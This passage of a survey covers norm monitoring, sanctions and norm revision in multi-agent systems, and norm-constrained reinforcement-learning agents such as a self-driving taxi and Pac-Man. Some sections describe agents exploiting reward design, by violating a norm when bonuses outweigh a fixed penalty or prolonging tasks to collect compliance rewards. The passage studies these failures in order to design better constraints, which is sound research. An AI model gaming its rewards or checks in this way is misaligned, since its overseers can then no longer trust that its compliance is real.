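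A designer cannot rewrite a law or a signed contract to fit what a monitor can observe, but the monitor can try to infer the actions it missed. If it sees a passenger outside a gate and later on the platform, and the gate is the only way in, it can conclude that the passenger went through. The designer can also look for a better set of monitors at the same cost. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study which monitors to deploy on a fixed budget when each can observe only part of the system. Criado, in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes a monitor that selects what to observe and then checks compliance using incomplete information. In simulations and benchmark tests, this monitor detected more violations and fulfilments than other methods that run in reasonable time, but slightly fewer than optimal methods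 that take too long to run.

### When the monitor makes mistakes

An imperfect camera in the ring-road example leaves some questions unanswered, but every answer it gives is correct. Real equipment also gives wrong answers. Suppose passengers make 10,000 trips, 200 of them without a ticket. The monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other trips:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
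|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Valid ticket | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Almost 99% of the monitor's verdicts are right, yet 98 of the 278 passengers it flagged, about 35%, had a ticket. The monitor rarely flags a passenger who has a ticket, but there are 49 times as many trips with a ticket as without one.

As violations become rarer, a larger share of flagged passengers are innocent. If only 20 of the 10,000 trips lacked a ticket, the monitor would catch 18 violators and flag about 100 innocent passengers. If the operator fined everyone flagged, roughly 85% of the fines would go to innocent passengers.

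A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. In the original case, a second check with the same error rates would confirm 162 of the 180 violators and only about one of the 98 innocent passengers. The operator would miss 38 violators instead of 20, but over 99% of the remaining reports would be correct. But if the scanner cannot read a certain type of ticket, scanning the ticket again will repeat the mistake, so a person would have to look at it.

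False alarms also reduce an agent's incentive to comply. In the earlier example with a €3 ticket, a €60 fine and a 6% chance of being caught, travelling without a ticket cost €3.60 on average, so the agent bought one. Now suppose the inspectors also fine 1% of the passengers who have tickets. Buying a ticket then costs €3 plus an average of €0.60 in wrongful fines, which makes €3.60, so the agent no longer gains anything by complying. In general, a cost-minimising agent buys a ticket only if:

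ticket price < fine × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point therefore improves compliance as much as raising the detection rate by one point, and it also means that fewer innocent passengers are flagged.

### Evidence that both parties to a contract accept

A company that expects unfair treatment can refuse to sign a contract. Modgil, Oren and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* that both false alarms and missed violations will keep participants away. A buyer will stay out if it may be sanctioned even after paying, and a supplier will stay out if buyers can avoid paying without consequences.

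In their example, a supplier notifies a purchaser that goods are in stock. Within seven days, the purchaser's buying department must either cancel the order or accept it, and if it accepts, the finance department must pay. The duty does not apply if the supplier has been declared bankrupt.

The monitor needs evidence of payment, but the most obvious kinds each let one party cheat. If payment counts only when the supplier reports it, the supplier can take the money and say nothing, and the finance department gets the sanction. If a message from the finance department is enough, the department can send one without paying.

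Modgil and colleagues therefore require the parties to agree in advance on what counts as fulfilment or violation and whom they trust to observe it. They might agree that the duty is fulfilled when the money is in the supplier's account, and that the bank will report this to the monitor. The recorded agreement also makes sanctions harder to dispute.

The monitor represents each norm as a network of states and transitions, much like the machine for the ticket rule, and labels the transitions with the facts the parties agreed on. It can then report when a norm comes into force, when somebody fulfils or violates it, and when it expires. A norm may change status repeatedly. For example, a driver who keeps crossing the centre line alternates between violating and fulfilling the duty to drive on the left.

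Modgil and colleagues also want the monitor to explain each violation so that the right party bears responsibility. If the buying department accepts the goods and the finance department doesn't pay, the purchaser as a whole has broken the norm, but a report naming only the purchaser wouldn't show which department was at fault.

A proof of concept monitored software agents under an aerospace contract that requires service sites to repair aircraft engines within a set time. The method depends on finding an observer whom everybody trusts. In the water market, nobody could report who had opened which tap. Even a trusted observer can make mistakes, so the bank's report may be wrong even when everyone has agreed to accept it.

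### Paying agents to watch each other

When a system is too large for its operator to check everything, the agents could check one another. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) consider a website where agents post content that must not be abusive or copyrighted. Checking a post takes some effort, so the agents need a reward. Fines can't reliably fund the reward, because an agent that owes a fine can leave and return under a new identity.

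The researchers use tokens instead. An agent spends one token to post and earns tokens by finding a bad post before it appears. An agent with no tokens cannot post, so it has a reason to look for violations.

The first case is violations that agents commit by accident. If a fraction b of posts is bad, whoever finds a bad post receives 1/b tokens. For example, if one post in five is bad, the reward is five tokens. Checking a post therefore earns one token on average, which is the price of a post.

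The system has to keep the number of tokens steady. With too many in circulation, nobody needs to monitor, and with too few, agents cannot afford to post. Tokens therefore pass from agent to agent. A poster pays a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent pays the finder. Agents volunteer to monitor whenever their own supply falls below a threshold.

Alechina and colleagues proved that if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, this arrangement can be stable, meaning no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by acting differently. Every post is then checked, and no violation reaches the site. But it is also stable for nobody to monitor and everyone to post freely, so the operator has to steer the agents towards the better outcome, for instance by announcing it and asking them to follow it.

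Monitoring is not always worth the effort. Suppose a post benefits its author by 1, checking it takes the monitor effort equal to α, and a published violation harms the system by C. If a fraction b of posts are violations, monitoring increases the total benefit only if C is greater than (b + α)/b. For example, if b is 0.2 and α is 0.1, C has to exceed 1.5.

Deliberate violations are harder to prevent. Alechina and colleagues proved that no stable arrangement can stop all of them. If monitors caught every bad post, no agent would gain by submitting one. Monitors would then have nothing to find, so they would save effort by reporting that posts were fine without checking them. Agents could then gain by submitting bad posts again.

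The researchers propose checking posts at random and accepting a small rate of violations. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to the agent that writes it, a bad one is worth κ if it gets through, and a rejected post is worth nothing. The system checks each post with probability 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 2, it checks half of all posts, so a bad post is worth 2 half the time and 0 the other half. Its average value is 1, the same as a good post's, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

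The designer then chooses a tolerable rate of bad submissions, β*, and pays monitors 1/β* tokens for each one they find. At a rate of 1%, the reward is 100 tokens. If the observed rate β drifts from the target, the system changes the probability of a check to 1 − β*/(βκ). With κ at 2, a rise to 2% would increase checks from half of all posts to three quarters, while a fall to 0.5% would stop checks until the rate rose again. The system needs some bad submissions, because otherwise the monitors would have nothing to find. At the 1% target, half of the bad submissions would escape a check, so about one submission in 200 would be a bad one that reached the site.

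In theory, a designer can make this rate as low as desired, but doing so requires knowing how much agents gain from breaking the rule. If the designer assumed that κ was 2 when it was really 3, bad posts would stop being worthwhile only when the system checked two thirds of submissions. By the formula, the system checks that many when 1.5% of submissions are bad, instead of the planned 1%.

Alechina and colleagues simulated the circulation of tokens. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one for a million rounds. Even from an extreme starting point, it came close within about five rounds per agent. With 100 agents, it strayed about ten times as far from the prediction. These results support the mathematics of the token supply, but they do not show whether real participants, or agents that other people had built, would monitor honestly, because the researchers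 had programmed the simulated agents to follow the volunteering rule.

The design also has to withstand cheating. New agents start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by spending its tokens, leaving and rejoining. Two agents might plan for one to submit a bad post and the other to collect the reward, but the system randomly picks both the monitor and the agent who pays, which removes the expected profit. An agent whose only goal is to cause damage is a bigger threat. In the basic version, every agent records everybody's tokens and the system stops if the records disagree, so one dishonest agent can shut it down. The researchers suggest protocols that reach agreement despite dishonest participants, but they did not prove that the whole system would survive such attacks.

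### Violations that need judgement

The token system assumes that anyone who checks a post can prove whether it breaks the rule, but many communities have standards that reasonable members disagree about. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) defines a violation in such a community as a submission that most members would consider unacceptable, so an unpopular submission that harms nobody can still be a violation. The paper combines tokens with peer prediction, which rewards reports according to how they relate to other people's reports and so does not need a known right answer. This mechanism keeps the probability of undetected violations low and resists collusion between monitors.

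Even when a monitor correctly detects that an agent broke the encoded rule, the agent may have had a good reason. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers discussed this problem at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025. Their report, *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues), treats deciding whether a deviation was legitimate as a research challenge alongside monitoring. A deviation may be justified because the program left out something that the original informal policy allowed. If a railway exempts children under five and the programmer forgets the exemption, a monitor will report every child under five on the train, even if its sensors are perfect. Somebody has to compare the monitor's reports with the original policy to find the mistake.

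## Setting sanctions and revising norms that fail

The designer chooses in advance how the system will respond when a monitor reports a violation, because agents that weigh a norm against their goals need to know the penalty for breaking it. If agents keep breaking the norm anyway, or obey it and the system still works badly, the designer must decide whether to change the sanction or the norm.

### How large a fine has to be

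A fine deters an agent that cares only about money if:

probability of detection × fine > gain from violating

With a €3 ticket and a €60 fine, the expected fine equals the ticket price at a detection rate of 5%. At any lower rate, riding without a ticket is cheaper on average. If the railway could afford to catch only 2% of riders without tickets, the fine would have to exceed €150 to deter them. Raising the fine costs less than hiring more inspectors, but it also does more harm to passengers the monitor flags by mistake.

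The agent acts on its own estimate of the detection rate, which may be wrong. Suppose inspectors catch 8% of violators, but a newly arrived agent believes they catch 2%. It expects to lose €1.20 on average, so it does not buy a ticket. Hiring more inspectors will not change its behaviour until it learns about them.

An agent also cannot lose more than it has. If its account holds €10, it loses at most €10 whether the fine is €60 or €600, so the railway would have to catch more than 30% of such agents to deter them.

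Some agents put a goal ahead of money altogether, as a BOID agent does if its desires outrank its obligations, and no fine will deter them. Others have a limit. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, describe drivers by how fast they want to go and the most they will pay to do it. In one example, 60% of drivers will pay a fine of up to 2 units for speeding, 30% will pay up to 3, and 10% will pay nothing:

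| Fine | Drivers with a reason to speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 0% |

Doubling the fine from 1 to 2 deters nobody, but the next increase deters 60% of drivers. Under the paper's definitions, making everyone comply requires a fine higher than the most any driver will pay, here 3, because a driver with that limit would still pay a fine of 3. The paper incorrectly states that a fine equal to the limit is enough.

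### Fines, repairs and exclusion

A designer who cannot deter an agent with a fine has other options:

| Sanction | Example on a railway | When it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Pay €60 | The agent has no money, or values the trip more |
| Repair duty | Buy a ticket now | The harm is permanent, or the agent refuses |
| Exclusion | A ban from the trains | The agent can return under a new identity |
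| Loss of reputation | A record that other operators can read | Nobody consults the record |
| Disapproval | A remark from another passenger | The agent gives it no weight |

Fornara and Colombetti (2008) point out in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions* that deterrence works only on agents that can reason about sanctions. Sanctions can also compensate the injured party, protect the system from further harm, or return it to an acceptable state. Excluding an agent, for example, protects the system even if the agent doesn't understand why it was excluded.

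Their main proposal is to separate what the violator must do from what others may do in response. They illustrate it with a falling-price auction like the fish market's. If a set time passes without a bid, the auctioneer must announce a lower price within a few seconds. An auctioneer who fails to do so must pay a fine by a deadline, and the auction software may then announce the price itself and lower the auctioneer's public reputation.

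The software marks the auctioneer's duty as violated when the auctioneer misses the deadline. If the auctioneer then pays the fine in time, the software marks the violation as extinguished. Otherwise, it marks the violation as irrecoverable. The auctioneer's record does not depend on whether anyone uses the power to punish, because the auctioneer is not responsible for what the enforcers do. An irrecoverable violation does not automatically lead to a further penalty, so a designer who wants one has to write another norm.

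A power to punish is different from a duty to punish. A ticket inspector may have the authority to fine passengers but still be free to let a confused tourist off. If the designer obliges the inspector to issue the fine, the inspector can violate that duty too, and somebody must be ready to punish the inspector. Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where this chain stops. For violations that must be punished, they assign the sanction to the software that runs the institution. This software doesn't make its own decisions, so it always applies the sanction unless it malfunctions.

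### Letting agents choose the sanction

A single authority may be unable to supervise a large, widely distributed system. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, therefore let individual agents detect violations, choose sanctions and apply them to others or themselves.

In N-2APL, the sanction is part of the norm, so the same breach always has the same consequence. Yan and colleagues write sanctions as separate rules with their own conditions. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline and has no emergency, a sanction rule produces a fine of 20 units. A second norm then multiplies the fine by a factor, here 10, and obliges Bob to collect the resulting 200 units from Alice within two seconds. If he fails to, another rule calls for his removal from the system. The program that interprets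 these rules only works out which sanctions are due, so an agent or other software has to carry them out.

One application of the method is a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and milk. A valve agent estimates how fast each liquid flows, and a norm requires every bottle to contain the right amount within a tolerance. The agent in charge of the filling station keeps a score of the valve agent's past performance. If the score falls below a threshold, the station agent orders the valve agent to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, it orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the agent that manages the whole plant can stop sending orders to that station and ask a person to repair it.

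These sanctions mostly correct the cause of the violation, because a fine can't prevent a valve from clogging. Yan and colleagues assume that agents always carry out the sanctions chosen for them. They programmed the case study but left measurements in the real plant to future work.

### Disapproval and hints

Disapproval is easier to apply than a fine or a ban, since any agent that witnesses a violation can express it. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) tested whether disapproval can replace some harsher sanctions. They simulated 100 agents in a pandemic, 30 of them infected at the start. Each agent moved between its home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic, and learned by trial and error which choices brought the most reward. A norm prohibited agents with symptoms from entering public places.

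The researchers compared five societies. In one, agents never reacted to violations. In the other four, agents reacted at the same overall rate, 38%, but in different ways. The penalty society used only forced quarantine. The other three used quarantine at a rate of 20% and a softer signal at a rate of 18%:

- **Telling:** a witness states the norm and the likely punishment. The violator treats this as half as serious as a real sanction.
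- **Emotion:** a witness shows disapproval, and the violator may feel guilty.
- **Hints:** a witness shows disapproval, and the violator may feel guilty and also infers that a punishment could follow. It gives this possible punishment 30% of the weight of a real one.

The table gives averages over 20 runs:

| Society | Healthy (%) | Died (%) | Vaccinated (%) | Infected agents at home (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
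| No reaction | 46.3 | 41.0 | 82.4 | 61 |
| Penalty only | 77.6 | 19.8 | 36.7 | 96 |
| Penalty and telling | 76.3 | 20.8 | 35.3 | 95 |
| Penalty and emotion | 67.1 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 95 |
| Penalty and hints | 97.5 | 2.1 | 93.6 | 99 |

The society with hints had by far the fewest deaths, and its agents also achieved more of their own goals. Tzeng and colleagues conclude that hints establish norms faster than hard sanctions or explicit messages.

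The results do not show that softer signals help in general. Replacing some quarantines with explicit messages made almost no difference, and replacing them with emotion alone made things worse. In this design, a hint combines an immediate emotional penalty with a warning about the future, while an explicit message gives only the warning. No society combined explicit messages with emotion, so the experiment cannot show whether agents benefited from the subtlety of hints or from receiving both effects at once.

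The societies also differed most in vaccination, which the norm did not require. Isolation rates were almost the same in all four societies that reacted to violations. One possible reason for the low vaccination rates under penalties is that the clinic was one of the forbidden public places and healthy agents looked ill 20% of the time, so a healthy agent risked quarantine by going there. But this would not explain why agents in the society with hints still went there.

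All the agents were honest and could interpret each other's signals. An agent from another designer might not recognise a hint, so agents in an open system would have to agree on what signals mean before relying on them.

### Adjusting fines while the system runs

Agents may respond to a fine as its designer expected, yet the norm may still not achieve its purpose. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz studied this on a simulated two-lane ring road. The city wants short trips and few stationary cars, and it fines drivers who exceed a speed limit. Their program monitors traffic, estimates how often the city meets its objectives when drivers obey the limit and when they break it, and changes the fine if the results are too poor. It makes separate estimates for light and heavy traffic, with and without an obstacle on the road.

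The overall success rate is:

P(success) = P(success | obeyed) × P(obeyed) + P(success | violated) × P(violated)

Here P(success | obeyed) is the probability of meeting the objectives when drivers obey the norm. If this is higher than the probability when they violate it, the program should reduce violations. If it is lower, the program should allow more violations, because the norm is doing harm.

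The simpler of two strategies, called synergy, moves to the nearest untried fine that should change violations in the right direction. The other, called sensitivity, also calculates how large the change should be:

change in violation rate = (target − current success rate) / (success rate when violated − success rate when obeyed)

Suppose the city meets its objectives 80% of the time when drivers obey the speed limit and 40% of the time when they speed, and half of them speed. The success rate is then 60%. To reach 70%, the violation rate must change by 0.1 / (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.25, from 50% to 25%. With the drivers in the earlier table, the closest available fine is 3, which leaves up to 30% of drivers speeding. If 30% speed, success rises to only 68%, so the program has to revise the fine again.

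The researchers tested both strategies with two speed limits and three populations of drivers. With four possible fines in each of four traffic conditions, there were 256 combinations to search. Sensitivity took an average of 4.98 steps to find a satisfactory combination, and synergy took 14.73. Three search methods that ignored the traffic data averaged 92.39 steps, largely because one of them took 209. The best of the three took 31, about six times as many as sensitivity.

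The program requires as input the amount each type of driver is willing to pay, which the operator of an open system may not know. It also assumes a perfect monitor and handles one norm at a time.

In one test, most drivers were cautious and the speed limit was 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h. In light traffic with an obstacle, every satisfactory combination required a violation rate between 9% and 17%, so the program was in effect searching for a fine low enough that some drivers would break a bad rule. Raising the limit would have been more sensible, but the program could change only the fine.

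### Rewriting a norm from recorded behaviour

To change the norm itself, a program has to find a rule that forbids harmful behaviour and allows the rest. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) studied this problem using records of behaviour, each labelled good or bad according to the system's objective. The task is to find one norm, with a condition and a deadline, that every bad record violates and no good record violates. They proved that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether one exists within a given number of changes to the current norm.

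Sometimes no norm of this form can separate good journeys from bad ones. Suppose a good journey passes through states 1, 2 and 3, and a bad one stays in state 1 for an extra step before continuing to 2 and 3. These norms depend on which states occur and in what order, and both are the same for the two journeys.

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore settle for a better norm instead of a perfect one. Their example is a rule that cars on a 10 km stretch of highway must not exceed 70 km/h between kilometre 2 and kilometre 7. The algorithm can change any of its three parts:

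| Part of the norm | Current | Relaxed | Tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | Kilometre 2 | Kilometre 4 | Kilometre 1 |
| Speed limit | 70 km/h | 80 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Where it ends | Kilometre 7 | Kilometre 5 | Kilometre 9 |

It can also restrict the rule to cars or trucks, or relax one part while tightening another, which the researchers call altering the norm. It takes the new values from the records. For example, it uses the speeds at which vehicles broke the rule to relax the speed limit, and the speeds on journeys that complied to tighten it. It limits the number of candidates to keep the search manageable.

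The algorithm then picks the candidate norm with the highest accuracy, which is the share of journeys the norm classifies correctly by allowing good ones and forbidding bad ones. Suppose there are six good journeys and six bad ones. A norm that allows five good journeys and forbids four bad ones has an accuracy of 75%. A stricter norm that forbids all six bad journeys, but also four good ones, has an accuracy of 67%. If bad journeys were dangerous, a designer might still prefer the stricter norm, and the method can use measures other than accuracy.

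The researchers ran 100 highway simulations, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed norm. Three quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the norm, and the rest ignored it. A journey was labelled good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions never reached 100 grams per second. The algorithm received only the labels, not the criteria behind them.

The original norms had an average accuracy of 54%, mostly because they were too lenient. Relaxing them raised this to 56%, tightening them to 75%, and altering them to 78%. The altered norms did equally well on journeys the researchers had held back from the same simulations. But they averaged only 59% on journeys from new simulations with no norm in force, where the original norms averaged 50%, the same as chance.

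This drop matters because agents change their behaviour in response to a new norm, so the norm will apply to behaviour that differs from what it was fitted to. The tests also measured only how well each norm sorted past journeys, not whether enforcing the revised norms would reduce emissions or travel times.

The records can even point the algorithm in the wrong direction. Suppose a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam, so that every vehicle obeys the limit and every journey is bad. The records then contain only bad journeys that the norm allows, so the algorithm can only propose a stricter norm, when the solution is to raise the limit. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest collecting data under several norms, or under none.

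### Who may change the rules

Both methods measure improvement by the operator's objectives. The agents affect the outcome through their behaviour, but they cannot object to a norm. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) lets agents request norm changes themselves.

Suppose Ana's agent skips the review of a withdrawn paper and the institution records a violation, because the reviewing norm has no exception for withdrawals. The agent's request for a change would go through five steps:

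1. The agent reports what it did, what happened, what it expected to happen and why. It sends this to a synthesiser, a program that handles requests from a group of agents.
2. The synthesiser rejects the request if changing the norms could not or should not solve the problem.
3. Otherwise, it takes a record of up to seven states around the event and gives it to a learning program. The program looks for a change to the rules that would produce the expected result, such as ending the duty when the author withdraws the paper.
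4. The other synthesisers vote. Each one checks whether its own agents could successfully take the same action under the new rules.
5. If a majority approves, a program called the Oracle makes the final decision by consulting a list of changes it must not accept.

The researchers built a working version that used InstAL to represent the norms and Jason to run the agents. Its agents always obey the norms and assume that any unwanted result is the norms' fault. An agent with a faulty plan would therefore ask for a new norm instead of changing its plan.

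Each synthesiser has information only about its own agents, so a majority may approve a change that harms the system as a whole. The Oracle is meant to prevent this, but it can block only harms that someone has listed in advance. Whoever writes that list can veto any change, so agents can propose new rules but the operator keeps the final authority.

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) look for signs that a norm conflicts with what its subjects value before an agent complains. A single violation may not indicate a problem, but a mask rule that most passengers ignore probably needs attention. A high compliance rate is harder to interpret, because agents may accept the norm or only fear the sanction. Ajmeri and colleagues found that existing revision methods usually consider only whether a norm is effective or obeyed.

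Ajmeri and colleagues also warn against revising norms too slowly or too quickly. Norms that change more slowly than the surroundings become irrelevant, like a vaccination requirement that outlasts the pandemic. If norms change too quickly, agents cannot coordinate, because each one has to predict which norms the others are following. They propose using control theory to find a sustainable rate, but nobody has yet worked out that rate for a real system.

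## Agents that learn from reward

Winikoff and colleagues could attach norms to an agent's plans because a programmer had already written the plans. An agent that learns by trial and error has no plan library. Programmers use such agents when the right behaviour is hard to write out step by step. *Reward Machines & Norms* (2025) gives the example of a machine that learns to walk.

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the current state, acts and receives a numerical reward. Over many trials it builds up an estimate, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. This is the total reward it expects if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate after every step:

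new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight future rewards get. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the action earns 5, the highest estimate in the next state is 15, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. The new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 15 − 10) = 11. Once the estimates settle, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. These choices are its policy.

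### Subtracting points for a violation

The simplest way to add a norm is to subtract points whenever the agent breaks it. Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, illustrates the weakness of this method with a self-driving taxi whose customer is waiting at the roadside. The speed limit is 50 km/h, and the taxi must not stop on the road because there is a car park nearby.

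| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

With a penalty of 30, stopping on the road is still worth 70, so the taxi stops. Driving on at 50 km/h becomes the best choice only when the penalty exceeds 40. Suppose the designer sets it at 50 and the taxi complies. If the company later adds a bonus of 30 for immediate pickups, stopping is worth 130 − 50 = 80, and the taxi breaks the rule again even though the norm is the same. A fixed penalty can guarantee compliance only if rewards have an upper limit.

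Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation does not work either. Alcaraz points out that the agent would then gain from a violation whenever its reward was negative, and that a second violation would bring no further penalty.

If the designer instead rewards compliance, the agent can collect points by prolonging its task, because it counts as complying with a norm even when the norm does not apply. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore changed an existing technique to penalise violations rather than reward compliance (*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, 2024).

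### A supervisor that filters actions

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, left the reward unchanged and placed a logic program between a trained agent and its moves. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man clears a maze of food pellets while two ghosts wander around. The player earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point for each time step and 500 for colliding with a ghost. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts scared for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a "vegan" norm that prohibits eating ghosts.

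Before each move, the program goes through four steps:

1. The agent sends the supervisor its current state and the moves it could make.
2. The supervisor turns the positions into facts and applies counts-as rules. Moving north, for example, counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach of the cell to the north.
3. A theorem prover works out which moves the norms forbid. Since Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, it must not move north.
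4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the agent takes the remaining one with the highest Q-value.

Pac-Man cannot predict where a ghost will go, so the supervisor removes any move that might end in eating one.

Sometimes every move breaks a norm, as when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then scores each move by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and forwards the moves with the highest score. Like ν-BDI's formula, this score gives every violation the same weight.

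The researchers ran 100 games for each of six combinations of policy and norms. The cautious policy had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the hungry policy had learned to eat scared ones. The "vegetarian" norm protects only the blue ghost.

| Policy | Norm | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | None | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
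| Hungry | None | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Cautious | Vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian, avoiding danger spots | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor stopped the hungry agent from eating ghosts without reducing the share of games it won. The smaller differences are less reliable. An agent that breaks the rule in two or three games per hundred could still play a hundred games without a violation, and the fall from 94% to 87% of games won could be due to chance.

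The last row shows the results after the researchers repaired the norms. The supervisor logs each violation with the state of the game, and in these logs the researchers found a case it could not prevent. If Pac-Man ate a power pellet and the blue ghost in the same step, the supervisor checked the move before the ghost became scared. The researchers identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. They did not have to retrain the agent, which is the main advantage of keeping the norms outside it.

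However, people had to find those four places. The supervisor checks only the next move, so it may allow a legal move that leads to a position where every move is illegal.

### Counting violations separately from reward

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, moved the supervisor into training. The theorem prover checks what the agent has done for violations, and the agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. In the taxi example, it rules out stopping on the road and driving at 70 km/h, then chooses 50 km/h over 30, and would do the same if immediate pickups earned a bonus.

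The agent compares violations only with other violations, so the size of the punishment hardly matters. Neufeld found that the method worked whatever the punishment and with several ways of combining the two objectives.

The norm-guided agent also learns to avoid traps. Suppose one legal move earns 10 points but leads to a corner where every further move breaks a norm, and another earns 8 points and leads to open space. The filter allows both, so the filtered agent takes the first. The norm-guided agent learns that the first move leads to a violation and takes the second. Because it accounts for later violations, it may also commit a small violation now to avoid several later.

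The disadvantage is that changing the norms requires retraining the agent. The two methods can also be combined. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) describe supervisors that filter actions, add punishments or do both. They build on one of these supervisors to explain the agent's behaviour as well as guide it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead expresses an agent's obligations in a logic designed for uncertain outcomes, but does not yet deal with conflicting norms.

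### When compliance always comes first

An agent that always puts compliance first may do nothing useful. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage.

They returned to penalties, but used a program to search for suitable penalty sizes. A small state machine tracks each norm, much like the monitors described earlier, and the agent loses points when the machine registers a violation. The agent also receives the machine's current state as an input, so it can learn to fulfil duties that have deadlines. The search program trains agents with different penalties and rates the results by a formula that combines game score and compliance. The formula gives more important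 norms more weight, but a large improvement on a minor norm can still outweigh a slight decline on a major one.

For the vegan norm, in a smaller maze, the best penalty was 1,637 points, over eight times the value of a ghost. An agent trained with a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network, ate 3.7 ghosts per game without norms and 0.009 with the penalty. It also won more games with the penalty (93% instead of 84%), but its average score fell from 1,490 to 869. The points it no longer earned from eating ghosts would account for the whole fall.

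Norms were harder to follow when they conflicted. The researchers added a more important duty to eat a ghost before the score reached 100, which Pac-Man could not fulfill without violating the other norm. An agent trained with another standard method, proximal policy optimization, violated the duty in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the required one. The deep Q-network violated the duty in 41% of games and won only 18% of all games.

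Neufeld and colleagues compared their agents with published results for two other methods. On the vegan norm, their agents had less than 0.01 violations per game, while the other methods had 0.06 and 0.19. On the vegetarian norm, their agents had 0.024 and 0.053, and the better of the other two methods had 0.03. Earlier tests of the supervisor found 0.02 and 0.04 violations per game in a larger maze, where ghosts are easier to avoid.

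The search can take up to about 2,500 hours of processor time for a single set of norms, because it involved training five agents on each of 100 sets of penalties, and the longest training runs took about five hours on one processor core. The designer would have to repeat the search if the norms or the rewards changed.

### Stakeholders who argue about a norm

In all these systems, someone has already decided what the norms are and when they apply. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO is designed for situations where the people affected disagree. It combines norm-guided learning with two earlier designs, AJAR and Jiminy.

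AJAR trains an agent with a panel of software judges, one for each moral value. A judge for environmental sustainability might count "low gas emissions" as an argument for the agent and "high gas emissions" as an argument against it. Other arguments can defeat these. For example, the fact that a machine rarely runs can defeat the argument that its emissions are high. The judge's score can be the share of surviving arguments that favour the agent, so if two favour it and one opposes it, the score is 0.67. AJAR then combines the judges' scores with the task reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh a poor moral score, just as it can outweigh a penalty.

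Jiminy advises an agent on which actions are permissible. It represents each stakeholder by an avatar, a set of rules for producing that party's arguments. In a smart home, the stakeholders might be the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Before the agent acts, Jiminy compares their arguments. If this does not settle the matter, it combines the stakeholders' norms and repeats the reasoning. If that also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder has priority. But this process has to run while the agent is working, and Jiminy cannot learn from the results of its advice. The deployed system also contains every stakeholder's model, which may include private information.

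π-NoCCHIO holds the debate during training, after each action. Suppose a taxi has stopped on a city road near an almost empty car park, and the avatars represent the taxi company and the police:

1. The program turns the state into plain facts, such as "on the road" and "car park within 40 metres".
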